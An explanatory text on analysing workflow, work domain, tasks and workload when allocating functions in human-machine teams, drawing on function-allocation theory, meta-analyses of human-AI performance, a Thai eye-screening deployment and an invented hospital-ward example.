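# Workflow, domain, task and workload analysis for designing human-machine teams

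## What has to be known before a human-machine team is designed

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more machines whose actions toward a shared goal depend on each other. A fighter pilot and the system that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground form such a team. So do two people and an AI system photographing targets together on a reconnaissance flight. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have worked on such teams since the mid-twentieth century, at first mainly in aviation.

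The central design decision is function allocation, which means deciding which person or machine does each part of the work. Designers need to understand the work to make this decision well, and four analyses supply most of that understanding. Workflow analysis describes how work moves over time between people, machines and records. Work domain analysis describes the purposes, constraints and resources of the work, regardless of who does it or in what order. Task analysis breaks down what someone must do to reach a goal. Cognitive workload analysis estimates the demand that work places on a person's limited attention, memory and decision capacity.

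### Solo and duet

A list of tasks leaves out interdependence, the relationships through which team members manage their reliance on one another in joint work. For example, the same sheet music may serve for one pianist or two, but two pianists also have to listen to each other, keep a common tempo and recover when one of them slips.

In this invented example, one nurse looks after eight patients on a hospital ward during a twelve-hour night shift, and a doctor is on call elsewhere in the building. Every four hours the nurse measures each patient's pulse, breathing, blood pressure and temperature and enters the figures in the record. Once an hour, software reads the record, scores each patient's risk of deterioration and raises an alert on the nurse's phone if a score crosses a threshold.

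The software's dependence on the nurse is required, meaning that it cannot produce a score without the nurse's measurements. The nurse's dependence on the software is opportunistic, since an experienced nurse can spot a failing patient unaided and the score only makes this faster or more reliable. Dependence also varies in when and how members interact. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) borrows four classes from psychology: pooled (members contribute without interacting), sequential (one must act before another can), reciprocal (two members go back and forth) and intensive (everyone works on the problem at once). Measuring and then scoring is sequential, while a phone call in which nurse and doctor settle on a treatment is reciprocal.

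*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) credits Matt Johnson and colleagues, who develop methods for analysing interdependence, with turning the idea into requirements for a machine. People need observability, predictability and directability from a teammate. Observability means being able to see what the teammate is doing and what it knows. On the ward, the nurse should be able to see how old the blood pressure reading behind a score is. Predictability means being able to anticipate what the teammate will do, such as whether a slightly faster pulse will set off an alert. Directability means being able to influence the teammate, for instance by silencing alerts about a patient the doctor is already treating.

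Whether a machine that meets these requirements should be called a "teammate" is still disputed. Choudhuri and colleagues report that critics think collaborative language hides the human labour behind AI systems and gives machines credit that belongs to people. A human colleague can also take responsibility for a mistake. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defends the word, arguing that a teammate need not be human-like because people and dogs make good teams. It also argues that giving AI systems human-like features is misleading, and that calling a system a teammate does not determine who is in control.

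Definitions of teaming are loose. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes teaming from collaboration, but its short definitions of both describe people and machines pursuing a shared goal through interaction. While screening the literature, Hughes and Habli excluded 111 papers that used "human-AI teaming" only as a label for the performance of a system that included a person, and gave no further detail of the set-up. The 53 experimental papers they analysed covered five quite different types of team, so findings from one type may not apply to another. The dispute over the term matters less for design than it seems, because the nurse relies on the score whether or not anyone calls the software a colleague.

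### Dividing work by list and by level

The oldest way of allocating functions is to compare abilities. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on a future air navigation and traffic control system, and one of its chapters contained eleven statements about who does what better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint them:

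| People surpass machines of the day at | Machines of the day surpass people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
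| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

A designer who followed the Fitts list literally would automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Later writers nicknamed this approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Several entries in the left-hand column are now outdated, as Fitts and his co-authors partly expected. They wrote that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", and listed training, maintaining skills and cost as further considerations.

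De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory that explains which functions end up automated, not as a procedure for engineers. They argue that more detailed successors cover narrower ground and that many have been tested only in laboratories. The defence is fair but incomplete, since they also concede that the list takes no account of fatigue, time pressure or the connections between functions, all of which a ward manager needs to know about when deciding what to automate. Practice has changed little. According to *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics*, most methods still start from the strengths and weaknesses of individual people and machines.

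A second tradition replaced the either-or choice with a scale. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out levels of automation, now usually listed as ten. At level 1 the human does everything, at level 2 the computer offers a full set of alternatives, and at level 10 the machine carries out the whole task without human help. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, let the level differ between acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The ward software has a high level of automation for analysis and a low level for decisions, and it takes no action on patients. The operator or the system can also change the levels during the work.

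### The substitution myth

Both traditions drew the same objection. In 1997 Sarter and colleagues coined the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over a task without changing anything else. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, used this idea to argue against allocation lists. They argued that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a list of who does what misses its main effect. They wanted designers to ask how people and machines can get along together.

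Suppose that before the software arrived, the ward's nurse worked out each score by hand after each round of measurements. Three rounds of eight patients make 24 scores a night, so at one minute each the software saves 24 minutes. But it produces 96 scores a night, and only 24 of them can follow a fresh set of measurements. The other 72 use measurements up to three hours old. If the hospital decides that hourly scores need hourly measurements, and one set takes five minutes, measuring grows from two hours of the shift to eight. Answering alerts and checking doubtful scores, the hidden work of managing automation, would add to that time.

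*Requirements for effective function allocation* distinguishes taskwork, which the goal itself requires, from teamwork, the extra functions needed to coordinate agents when taskwork is divided between them. Each agent must be capable of all the functions it is assigned, including teamwork. On a hospital ward, measuring a pulse is taskwork. Telling the doctor why a score has jumped is teamwork, so it would not appear in a list of the ward's original tasks.

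How much of the older approach remains valid is less clear than Dekker and Woods suggest. Parasuraman and colleagues, who worked within the levels tradition, accepted that automation changes human activity and can impose new coordination demands. The National Academies committee also reports a rebuttal by Kaber and Endsley, who argue that levels need not be fixed and that they give researchers a systematic way to study effects on awareness and workload. Dekker and Woods's objection holds against any method that only compares abilities, but it doesn't show that abilities are irrelevant, and experiments suggest that they matter a good deal.

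### What experiments on combined performance have found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments reported the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). A manager who cared only about the measured outcome would therefore have done better, on average, to use whichever was stronger alone.

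The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI system, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI system was better, the combination did worse than the AI system, by 0.54. One set of experiments in the analysis found both patterns with the same design and the same AI accuracy, 73%. In sorting bird images, people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination 69%, below the AI system's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule advice about it.

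This evidence is of limited use for design. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, so both parties mostly did the same job. Only three experiments gave people and machines separate sub-tasks in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 is almost uninformative because its interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87. The analysis also required a solo score for each party, so it excluded tasks that one of them cannot do alone, which are the required dependences.

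*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022–23, but newer evidence does not suggest that results are improving. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI, and by October 2026 had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experimenters test the AI system by itself.

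In the update, results were better where people and AI divided the labour, for example by handling different sub-tasks, whether the baseline was people alone or the better of the two. The 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of this kind. The new result is what one would expect if the allocation of work matters, but comparisons between studies can't establish a cause, since experiments that divide labour may differ from the others in many ways.

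*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation for the disappointing average. Only ten of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis had any condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case. A typical participant did 30 trials in one session, without practice or feedback, and so had little chance to discover when the machine was reliable. Explanations from the AI system were associated with a loss of 0.31 standard deviations when participants got no feedback. With feedback, the estimate was a gain of 0.30, though its interval included zero. No study had varied feedback experimentally. If this explanation is right, the ward is a hard case, because when the nurse acts on an alert and the patient stays well, nobody can tell whether the alert was false or the treatment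 worked.

Some human-AI teams outperform both the person and the AI working alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on their own solo performance, even on questions the AI could not solve by itself, which simply copying its answers would not explain. Clinical evidence remains thin. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. In two of them, pooled, clinicians using a language model scored about five percentage points higher on diagnosis and management, but the range predicted for a new setting ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Three studies that measured time showed no overall saving. Wang and colleagues call for trials inside real workflows, and a hospital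 would probably need such trials to decide, because the predicted range is so wide.

### The four analyses and their order

What a particular ward should automate depends on facts about its own work, which none of these averages can supply. The four analyses collect those facts from different angles.

| Analysis | Question | Inputs | Product | What it shows about dependence between roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
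| Workflow | How does work move in time between people, machines and records? | Observation, interviews, time stamps | A map of steps, waits, handovers and workarounds | Who waits for whom, and where a handover can fail |
| Work domain | What purposes, constraints and resources shape the work, whoever does it? | Rules, equipment records, expert interviews | A map linking purposes to resources | Which roles share a resource or serve the same purpose |
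| Task | What must someone do, notice and decide to reach the goal? | Procedures, observation, accounts of difficult cases | A breakdown of goals, with the cues and judgements behind decisions | Which steps need information or action from someone else |
| Cognitive workload | How much attention, memory and decision capacity does the work take, and when? | Task timings, ratings, performance measures | A profile of demand over the shift | When a person has no capacity left to check, help or take over |

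Task analysis comes in two forms. Hierarchical task analysis breaks a goal into smaller goals, while cognitive task analysis uncovers the cues, judgements and decisions that an observer cannot see.

Roth, Sushereba and Militello reviewed the function allocation literature and found that most projects had used a single method. They recommend instead that teams analyse the work's demands, look for alternative ways to distribute the work, examine interdependencies in both routine and unexpected conditions, and compare the resulting options. Ernst, Militello and Roth applied a similar sequence to crew sizes and function allocation for a planned US Army attack reconnaissance aircraft. Their sequence starts by describing the future setting and its demands and developing design concepts, then refines those concepts through activities that include modelling and simulation.

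A design team usually starts by establishing the operating conditions, which are the staffing, time pressure, equipment, data quality, environment and disturbances under which people and machines will work. It then analyses workflow, domain, tasks and workload, sets out in a table who relies on whom, allocates functions and tests the result. At each step the team has to watch for differences between work as imagined, which is how procedures and designers describe it, and work as done, which is how people actually carry it out. For example, the ward's procedure may have the nurse enter each measurement at the bedside. If the nurse instead writes all eight sets on paper and types them in at the end of the round, the midnight scores use the figures from eight o'clock.

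The analyses have to be repeated because an allocation changes the work they described. Hourly measurement, for example, would make the ward's first workload profile obsolete before the software went live. The machine may change as well. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that AI agents, systems that plan and carry out many steps by themselves, can behave differently after a model update, a new instruction or a change in what the system remembers, sometimes without the user's knowledge. A team that includes such a system also has to revisit its analyses after deployment, whenever the system no longer behaves as they described.

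## Choosing the operating conditions the analyses must cover

The four analyses describe only the work that analysts examine. If analysts watch the ward only on quiet nights with full staff and a working network, their maps and workload profiles will be accurate for those nights but may be wrong under other conditions. The official description of the work usually leaves out the conditions that cause trouble, so a design team can't safely use it to choose which conditions to cover.

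### Work as imagined and work as done

Everyone who designs a tool, draws up a roster or investigates an accident has to imagine how work is done. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, Hollnagel (2017) distinguishes people who plan their own day, and soon notice and adjust when the plan is wrong, from people who write procedures for others to follow elsewhere and later. The procedure writers get little such correction, and their information is often incomplete, late or partly obsolete. They also assume that the equipment will run and the planned number of staff will turn up.

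The descriptions that are easiest for a design team to get all tend to describe work as imagined. Procedures do so for the reasons Hollnagel gives. Managers' accounts do too. According to *Images of Work* (1998), how people get work done differs observably from how those in charge talk about it. A manager of the example ward would learn about the night mostly from the record, which shows eight complete sets of measurements but not that the first set stayed on a sheet of paper for half an hour. Laboratory trials also tend to describe work as imagined, because experimenters choose clean inputs and remove interruptions to measure the machine by itself.

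Observation is better but still indirect. *Work-as-Done and Its Proxies* (Shorrock, 2021) lists observed work alongside prescribed, simulated and disclosed work (what people tell others about their work) as stand-ins for work as done. A nurse who is being observed may enter every reading at the bedside, even if she doesn't normally do so.

A gap between the two descriptions does not mean anyone is at fault. Early work study treated the plan as correct and departures from it as less effective. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams, in *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, compare the two without insisting that either is right. The nurse who writes readings on paper may be avoiding eight separate log-ins. If the hospital enforced bedside entry, the software would get more current readings, but the nurse would lose the time saved. A designer needs to know about that trade-off before deciding, so Hollnagel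 recommends finding out what determines how people do the work instead of forcing practice to match the plan.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

In a well-known case from Thailand, described in a study published in 2020, an AI system faced conditions that its laboratory tests had left out. The system screened for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and its health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

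*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses photographed patients' eyes at check-ups and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere. Most nurses felt able to spot the disease but not to grade it. "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it," one said. They typically emailed normal-looking images in batches that covered several weeks, and the results came back one to two weeks later. If an image looked abnormal, some nurses sent it by instant message and usually had an answer within days. MIT Technology Review reports that the whole process took up to ten weeks, which is plausible if an image waited several weeks before its batch was sent.

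Google Health built a deep-learning system that could identify signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy, a level its team called "human specialist level". In principle, it could return a result in less than ten minutes. The team installed it in 11 clinics. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Emma Beede, a Google researcher, describes eight months of regular visits to watch nurses carry out screenings and to interview them.

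The developers had trained the system on high-quality scans and, to protect its accuracy, designed it to reject images below a quality threshold. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or the freedom to miss work. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing rejected photographs, and were especially frustrated when they could see no disease in them.

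Slow connections caused further delays because the system had to upload each image for processing. One nurse described patients who had been waiting since six in the morning at a clinic that screened only ten people in its first two hours. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses, worried about the time and cost of the journeys, discouraged patients from taking part in the study.

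The system also let nurses identify positive cases on the spot and refer patients sooner. Beede called one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, "unstoppable" with the tool. The National Academies committee overstated the problem when it wrote that the system "proved unusable" in the clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. For disease that threatened sight, the system was 94.7% accurate. It caught 91.4% of cases, while the retina specialists who checked every image caught 84.8%, and the two had almost the same false alarm rate.

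The model was therefore about as accurate in Thai clinics as its laboratory results had suggested. The problems came from the lighting, the internet connections, the number of patients and the distance to the next clinic, none of which is measured by accuracy. Even the trial's referral figure, 31.5% of patients, combines referrals for disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so a planner can't tell from it how many people travelled because of an ungradable image.

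### What later deployments did differently

The first remedy came during the study, when Beede's team changed the protocol but not the model. Until then, an ungradable image had led to an automatic referral. Under the new protocol, eye specialists reviewed each ungradable image with the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral. This reduced unnecessary travel but restored some of the dependence on remote specialists that the system was meant to reduce.

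Google later deployed the system more widely. In *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, the company advises developers to validate a model in real clinics and keep monitoring it after launch, since patients and surroundings change. It also observed that clinics sometimes adjusted patient education and scheduling in ways nobody had anticipated, as critics of the substitution myth would predict.

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such monitoring. US ophthalmologists regraded photographs from a sample of about 1% of the patients whom the system had screened at 45 sites in southern India between 2019 and 2023. The system had caught 97.0% of severe cases. Of 4,537 patients, 596 (13%) had photographs that could not be graded. This rate is not comparable with the higher Thai rejection rate, because it describes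 a later sample of patients, while the Thai rate counts images that the system rejected on the day.

Other developers have built systems that give results without a network connection. Ophthalmology Times' *Offline smartphone AI accurately detects DR, glaucoma, and AMD in real-world study* describes a system in Pune, India, that runs entirely on a handheld camera. A clinic with such a camera still needs someone to take a usable photograph.

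### Listing what varies and choosing what to watch

A team has to establish what the National Academies committee calls the "context of use", which covers the users, their activities, the division of work between people and machines, the range of situations that can arise and the wider setting. Nobody can observe all of this, so the team has to sample it.

The team starts by listing the conditions that vary: staffing, load, data quality, environment, equipment failures and unusual cases. It finds much of this in rosters, incident reports and network logs, and learns the rest from the people who do the work. For the Thai clinics, the list would have included the light in the screening room, the upload speed, the number of patients per hour and the distance to the nearest specialist.

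Most variations do not matter. To rule them out, the team asks the people who do the work whether, under a given condition, they would take different steps, change the order, use other information or rely on someone else. If they answer no to all four, the condition needs no separate study. Some conditions matter mainly in combination. Six factors with two states each give 64 combinations, so the team keeps only those in which one problem makes another worse, such as a network failure on a short-staffed night, when the nurse does not have time to keep paper records.

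Finally, the team chooses sites, shifts and people to cover the conditions that remain. Sites should differ in the factors that matter, which rules out studying only the hospital that volunteered most eagerly. The people should include newcomers as well as experts, and those at the far end of a dependence, such as the doctor on call. For the example ward, with invented figures, the result might look like this:

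| Condition | What changes in the work | What the analysts need to find out | How to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal night: one nurse, eight patients | Three rounds of measurements take two hours in all | When readings reach the record, and how the nurse checks an alert | Watch full shifts with several nurses |
| Short-staffed night: one nurse, twelve patients | The rounds take three hours, and alerts interrupt them more often | Which checks the nurse postpones or drops | Pick nights from the roster |
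| Network failure from 3:30 to 6:30 | The nurse writes the four o'clock readings on paper, and at six the software still uses the midnight ones | Whether anyone notices that the scores rest on six-hour-old figures | Interview staff about past failures, and stage one |
| Patient without earlier readings, admitted at 2:00 | The software has no score before the first measurement and no trend after it | Whom the nurse asks about the patient, and how often the nurse measures | Follow new admissions, and interview the nurses who receive them |

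The last column follows partly from arithmetic. If a condition occurs on a proportion *p* of nights, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* randomly chosen nights is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one night in five is short-staffed and one in fifty has a network failure, ten nights of observation give an 89% chance of seeing a short-staffed night but only an 18% chance of seeing a failure. The observers would need 149 nights for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

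The list of operating conditions will never be complete. The National Academies committee notes that rare events beyond an AI system's limits often come from subtle interactions that are hard to anticipate, and it found little guidance on how to design for them. A team can reduce the problem by continuing to add conditions once the system is in use.

### Designing for work that does not exist yet

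Designers study current work to build something that will change it, so even a perfect sample would describe the ward before the new system arrives. Woods and Dekker named this the envisioned world problem in 2000. They identified four properties that make visions of future work a poor basis for requirements. Sushereba, Militello and colleagues summarise these properties in *Envisioning User Requirements for First-of-a-Kind Future Rotorcraft*.

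Plurality means that the future could take many forms, each with different effects on the work. The hospital could score patients hourly, give them wearable sensors or have a remote nurse watch several wards. Visions of the future are also underspecified because they simplify. A plan may state that the software alerts the nurse but not who responds when the nurse is busy with another patient. Visions are easily ungrounded, or cut off from research, as when a plan assumes that a nurse with a risk score must outperform the nurse or the score alone. Their advocates also tend to be overconfident that only the predicted consequences will follow. On the ward, they would count the arithmetic saved and overlook the extra rounds of measurement.

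Miller and Feigh's *Addressing the envisioned world problem* describes two routes from present work to future work. On the technology-driven route, developers build a new capability and then fit it into the work. On the work-driven route, designers and operators first describe the future work together. They sort today's constraints into those likely to persist, such as physical laws, human abilities and legal limits, and those likely to change, and then decide what technology the work needs. On the ward, a nurse will still be able to attend to only one bed at a time, but the hospital can change its policy of taking measurements every four hours.

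Miller and Feigh prefer the work-driven route, and Sushereba and colleagues illustrate why with a helicopter sensor. Black Hawk crews flying medical evacuations in Afghanistan often had to land in dust thrown up by their own rotors. A forward-looking infrared sensor let them see through the dust, but many pilots chose not to fly with it. The sensor sat low on the landing strut, so pilots had to change how they landed. It was also expensive, and damaging it on landing counted as an accident of the most serious class, which the pilot had to report up the chain of command. Because it was not certified as a primary flight display, pilots could use it to locate the ground and obstacles but were not allowed to land by it in dust, its intended use.

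The sensor did what its designers intended. Someone could have listed its position, the accident rules and the certification as operating conditions before the first installation. Sushereba and colleagues' counterexample is less convincing. Developers took existing flight-management software to Army commanders in Afghanistan and asked how to improve it. The commanders wanted help choosing pilots for a mission by experience and recent practice, for example with night-vision goggles. The developers added this, and the Army later fielded a new program that included it. But the project began with a finished product and changed the work only modestly, so it hardly tests the method on a world that does not exist yet. Two illustrative cases can't show that the work-driven route generally gives better results. The stronger argument for it is that moving a sensor on a drawing costs less than moving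 it after it has been installed across a fleet.

Many teams cannot choose their route because their organisation has already bought the technology. A hospital in that position can still go through its list of operating conditions before switching the software on.

### When fieldwork is too slow or too narrow

Developers can reasonably object that an AI company may replace its model in less than the eight months the Thai fieldwork took, and that eleven clinics can't represent a country.

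The conditions of work often change more slowly than the technology, which weakens the objection about speed. A newer model might have handled dim photographs better, but the connections and the distances between clinics would have been the same. How representative the study must be depends on what the team wants to know. One clinic with a slow connection is enough to show that patients will queue while images upload. Estimating how many clinics have that problem takes a larger sample, but a telephone survey can provide it. A small field study becomes misleading when someone uses it to make that kind of estimate, for instance to forecast savings across a whole health service.

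Some conditions can't be observed at all. Sushereba and colleagues had this problem when studying crew sizes for a planned Army helicopter. To their knowledge, nobody in the Army was conducting electronic warfare from a helicopter, so they interviewed a Navy specialist in it, along with Army pilots who had flown attack missions or worked with unmanned aircraft. They asked pilots to recount challenging incidents and to consider how the envisioned technology or a different crew might help or hinder. They also drew on laboratory simulations of pilots controlling several unmanned aircraft at once.

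Interviews about past incidents can replace observation when an event is rare and memorable, as a network failure would be for most nurses. They work badly for routine adaptations, which people stop noticing. A nurse asked about difficult nights is unlikely to mention the sheet of paper in her pocket. Staged scenarios suit events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for, and equipment that does not exist yet, if they keep the pressures that shape the work. A rehearsed network failure with one patient and no interruptions would leave out those pressures, as a laboratory trial does. The team will therefore find it hard to do without some direct observation of ordinary shifts, if only because they learn from it what to ask about and what to stage.

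### Whether AI developers now study the context of use

In 2022 the National Academies committee found that developers of AI systems did not commonly analyse the context of use. It explained that most AI development took place in research settings and in industries, such as cars and consumer apps, where these methods were not standard practice. Regulation did little to encourage such analysis, since in 2020 the rules for approving medical AI in the United States and Europe focused mainly on accuracy. As a contrast, the committee cited a study of successful machine-learning tools in healthcare by Singer and colleagues (2021), which reported continual exchange between developers and the people who would use the tools.

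Eye screening has moved in that direction. *Planning an artificial intelligence diabetic retinopathy screening program*, from a group led by the University of Illinois Chicago, applied human-centred design at the planning stage. But Brant and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was little published data on how the screening algorithms performed in clinical use.

Evaluation is worse for language models in medicine. Science News' *Open wide and say AI, + H2O from fog and more* cites a review in which only 5% of evaluations used real patient data, and few looked at everyday tasks such as summarising a patient's visit. Real data would not be enough, since a developer can score a model against hospital records without watching a nurse use it. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports an experiment in which chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the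 laboratory, but when volunteers asked the questions in their own way, the results were worse than those from a Google search.

This evidence is indirect because it concerns how developers evaluate finished systems and includes little about what they studied before designing them. It gives no reason to think the committee's finding is out of date, except in a few fields such as eye screening.

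## Workflow analysis: recording how work moves between people and machines

Once a design team has chosen its sites, shifts and conditions, it can record how work moves between people and machines. In the invented ward example, the observation protocol allows three minutes per patient. An analyst who follows the nurse for a few nights finds that each patient takes five minutes, because the three minutes cover the measurements but not walking, cleaning equipment or typing. If the hospital moved to hourly measurement, a round of eight patients would take 40 minutes of every hour rather than the 24 expected from the protocol.

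To find such differences, the team reads the documents, shadows the workers, times the steps and extracts event logs. The team then draws a map of the workflow, marks variants and workarounds on it, and checks it with the workers, though few projects need all of these activities.

### Reading, shadowing and timing

The team starts with documents because they take little effort to gather. Procedures, forms and rosters give the official sequence of steps and list the people and machines to observe. These documents describe work as imagined, so the team checks them against how the work is actually done. The team can skip this step only if nobody has written anything down.

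Shadowing means following a worker through a shift and noting each step, each wait and where the information goes. Interviews alone rarely reveal as much, since most people know only their own part of the work. *Establishing Self-Harm Registers* describes a team of Indian and British clinicians and researchers who thought they understood a hospital's processes until they drew a diagram and could not tell which record system to search for patients. When two of them visited, they found that clinicians understood only the processes they dealt with directly, and that processes varied between departments. A team can skip shadowing if all the work happens on screen and the system records it in detail, but this is never true of a hospital ward.

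In a time-and-motion study, an observer also times each activity as it happens. Dall’Ora, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *How long do nursing staff take to measure and record*, timed 715 sets of vital signs on 16 wards in four English hospitals. A set took 3 minutes 45 seconds at the bedside, 5 minutes 1 second with preparation such as finding the equipment, and 6 minutes 26 seconds with unrelated interruptions as well. For eight patients, these definitions give rounds of 30, 40 and 51 minutes. A planner who uses a timing from another study therefore needs to know when the observers started and stopped the clock.

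From the same data, Dall'Ora and colleagues estimated that measuring five patients in one round takes 12% less time per patient than measuring one patient alone. Software that repeatedly alerts staff to take extra readings from individual patients would lose that saving.

Averages over a whole shift can hide its busiest hours. For *Implications for Virtual Nursing Role Development in Acute Nursing Care*, Sumner, Chew and colleagues (2026) had ten observers follow nurses through 48 whole shifts in Singapore. At night, registered nurses spent an average of 92 minutes entering data in the record, another 92 reading it and 59 on handover. They did two or more things at once for 117 minutes of the night. This multitasking peaked between six and seven in the morning, so an alert may be much harder to answer at half past six than at four.

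Defining the activity categories needs as much care as timing the work. Sumner and colleagues class 58% of the registered nurses' time at night as indirect care, but that category includes breaks. Observers also disagree. Pairs who coded the same half hour chose the same activity for 78% to 84% of the 30-second intervals. In 2025, Porter and colleagues reviewed studies that timed hospital doctors and found the methods too varied to pool the results, according to a summary by Reyes, a physician.

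The Hawthorne effect is the tendency to work differently under observation. Dall'Ora and colleagues asked staff about this after each of their 64 sessions, and in five sessions somebody felt that being observed had changed their behaviour. This low number is weak reassurance, since people don't always notice such a change or admit to it. If the record system timestamps each entry, a team can check more reliably by comparing entry times on observed nights with those on other nights.

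The Hawthorne effect can also make new equipment look better than it is. Earlier studies found that electronic recording saved nurses time, but the researchers had collected their data soon after the equipment arrived. Dall'Ora and colleagues studied established systems and found no saving. The one hospital that still used paper had the shortest average time. A single paper hospital is too little evidence to show whether electronic recording saves time, but the result is a good reason to time the work again some months after a launch.

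Analysts do not need to time the work when durations could not change the design. For example, a team deciding who should receive a warning needs to know what route information follows more than how long it takes.

### What an event log captures and misses

An event log can cover every night of the year, which no observer can. In the simplest logs, described in *Discovering Process Maps from Event Streams* (2018), each event has a case, an activity and a time. Process mining software groups the events by case, sorts each case by time and counts how often one activity directly follows another. It then draws a graph with a node for each activity and an arrow for each succession. According to *Efficient Time and Space Representation of Uncertain Event Data* (2020), most algorithms in commercial tools rely on this count and treat a frequent succession as a sign that one activity causes or must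 precede the other.

Here is an invented log from the ward, with patients as the cases:

| Case | Activity | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Bed 3 | Enter readings | 00:35 |
| Bed 5 | Enter readings | 00:37 |
| Bed 3 | Calculate score | 01:00 |
| Bed 5 | Calculate score | 01:00 |
| Bed 3 | Acknowledge alert | 01:14 |

The graph has three nodes. The arrow from "enter readings" to "calculate score" has a count of 2, and the arrow from "calculate score" to "acknowledge alert" has a count of 1. On average, 24 minutes pass between entering the readings and calculating the score. The one alert took 14 minutes to acknowledge.

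Someone shadowing the nurse would also have seen the nurse measure the patient in bed 3 at 00:10 and write the readings on paper. The readings were therefore 50 minutes old when the software used them, twice as old as they appeared in the log. When the alert arrived, the nurse was helping the patient in bed 7. The nurse reached bed 3 at 01:05, took the pulse again, phoned the doctor and acknowledged the alert only after hanging up. A manager with only the log would see a 14-minute delay, although the patient waited five minutes.

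Process mining can show only the parts of a process that a system records, although van der Aalst writes in *Process Mining* that it lets organisations "uncover their actual processes". *Time and Activity Sequence Prediction of Business Process Instances* (2016) points out that process mining usually assumes that the log contains every event and that every event refers to a real activity. Neither assumption is safe on a hospital ward, because a nurse's walk to a patient's bed may go unrecorded and a nurse in a hurry may tick off a check that she has not made.

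*Extracting and Pre-Processing Event Logs* (2022) describes two further limits. If a system records only the date, analysts have to guess the order of events on the same day. A standard log also follows only one kind of case. If the cases are patients, an analyst can't see that the patient in bed 7 delayed the response to bed 3, because nothing in the log connects the two. Graph-based formats can follow several kinds of case together, but they would still need an entry for the help given at bed 7.

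Logs are most useful when there are many cases, or when the important events are too rare to wait for. A team studying eight patients on ordinary nights probably does not need them.

### Drawing the map and checking it

The team then combines what it has learned in a map with one lane for each person or machine. For the alert about bed 3, the map might look like this:

| Lane | 00:00–00:32 | 00:32–00:40 | 01:00 | 01:05–01:14 |
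|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Measures eight patients and writes the readings on paper | Types the readings into the record | Helps the patient in bed 7 | Checks bed 3, phones the doctor, acknowledges the alert |
| Record | Still contains the eight o'clock readings | Receives the midnight readings | Supplies them to the software | |
| Software | | | Scores all patients and sends an alert about bed 3 | |
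| Doctor | | | | Takes the call |

Lanes make it easy to see where work passes from one party to another. If one person does the whole job, a plain list of steps will do.

A single map describes one course of events, so the team adds the common variants and the workarounds, which are departures from the procedure that people make to get the job done. The sheet of paper belongs on the map because a designer who left it out would assume that readings reach the software at once. Delays belong on the map too. Dall'Ora and colleagues cite a study in which nurses delayed or missed about 35% of the measurements scheduled by a protocol. A team that plans to automate part of the work can't skip this step, because the machine will also have to handle the variants.

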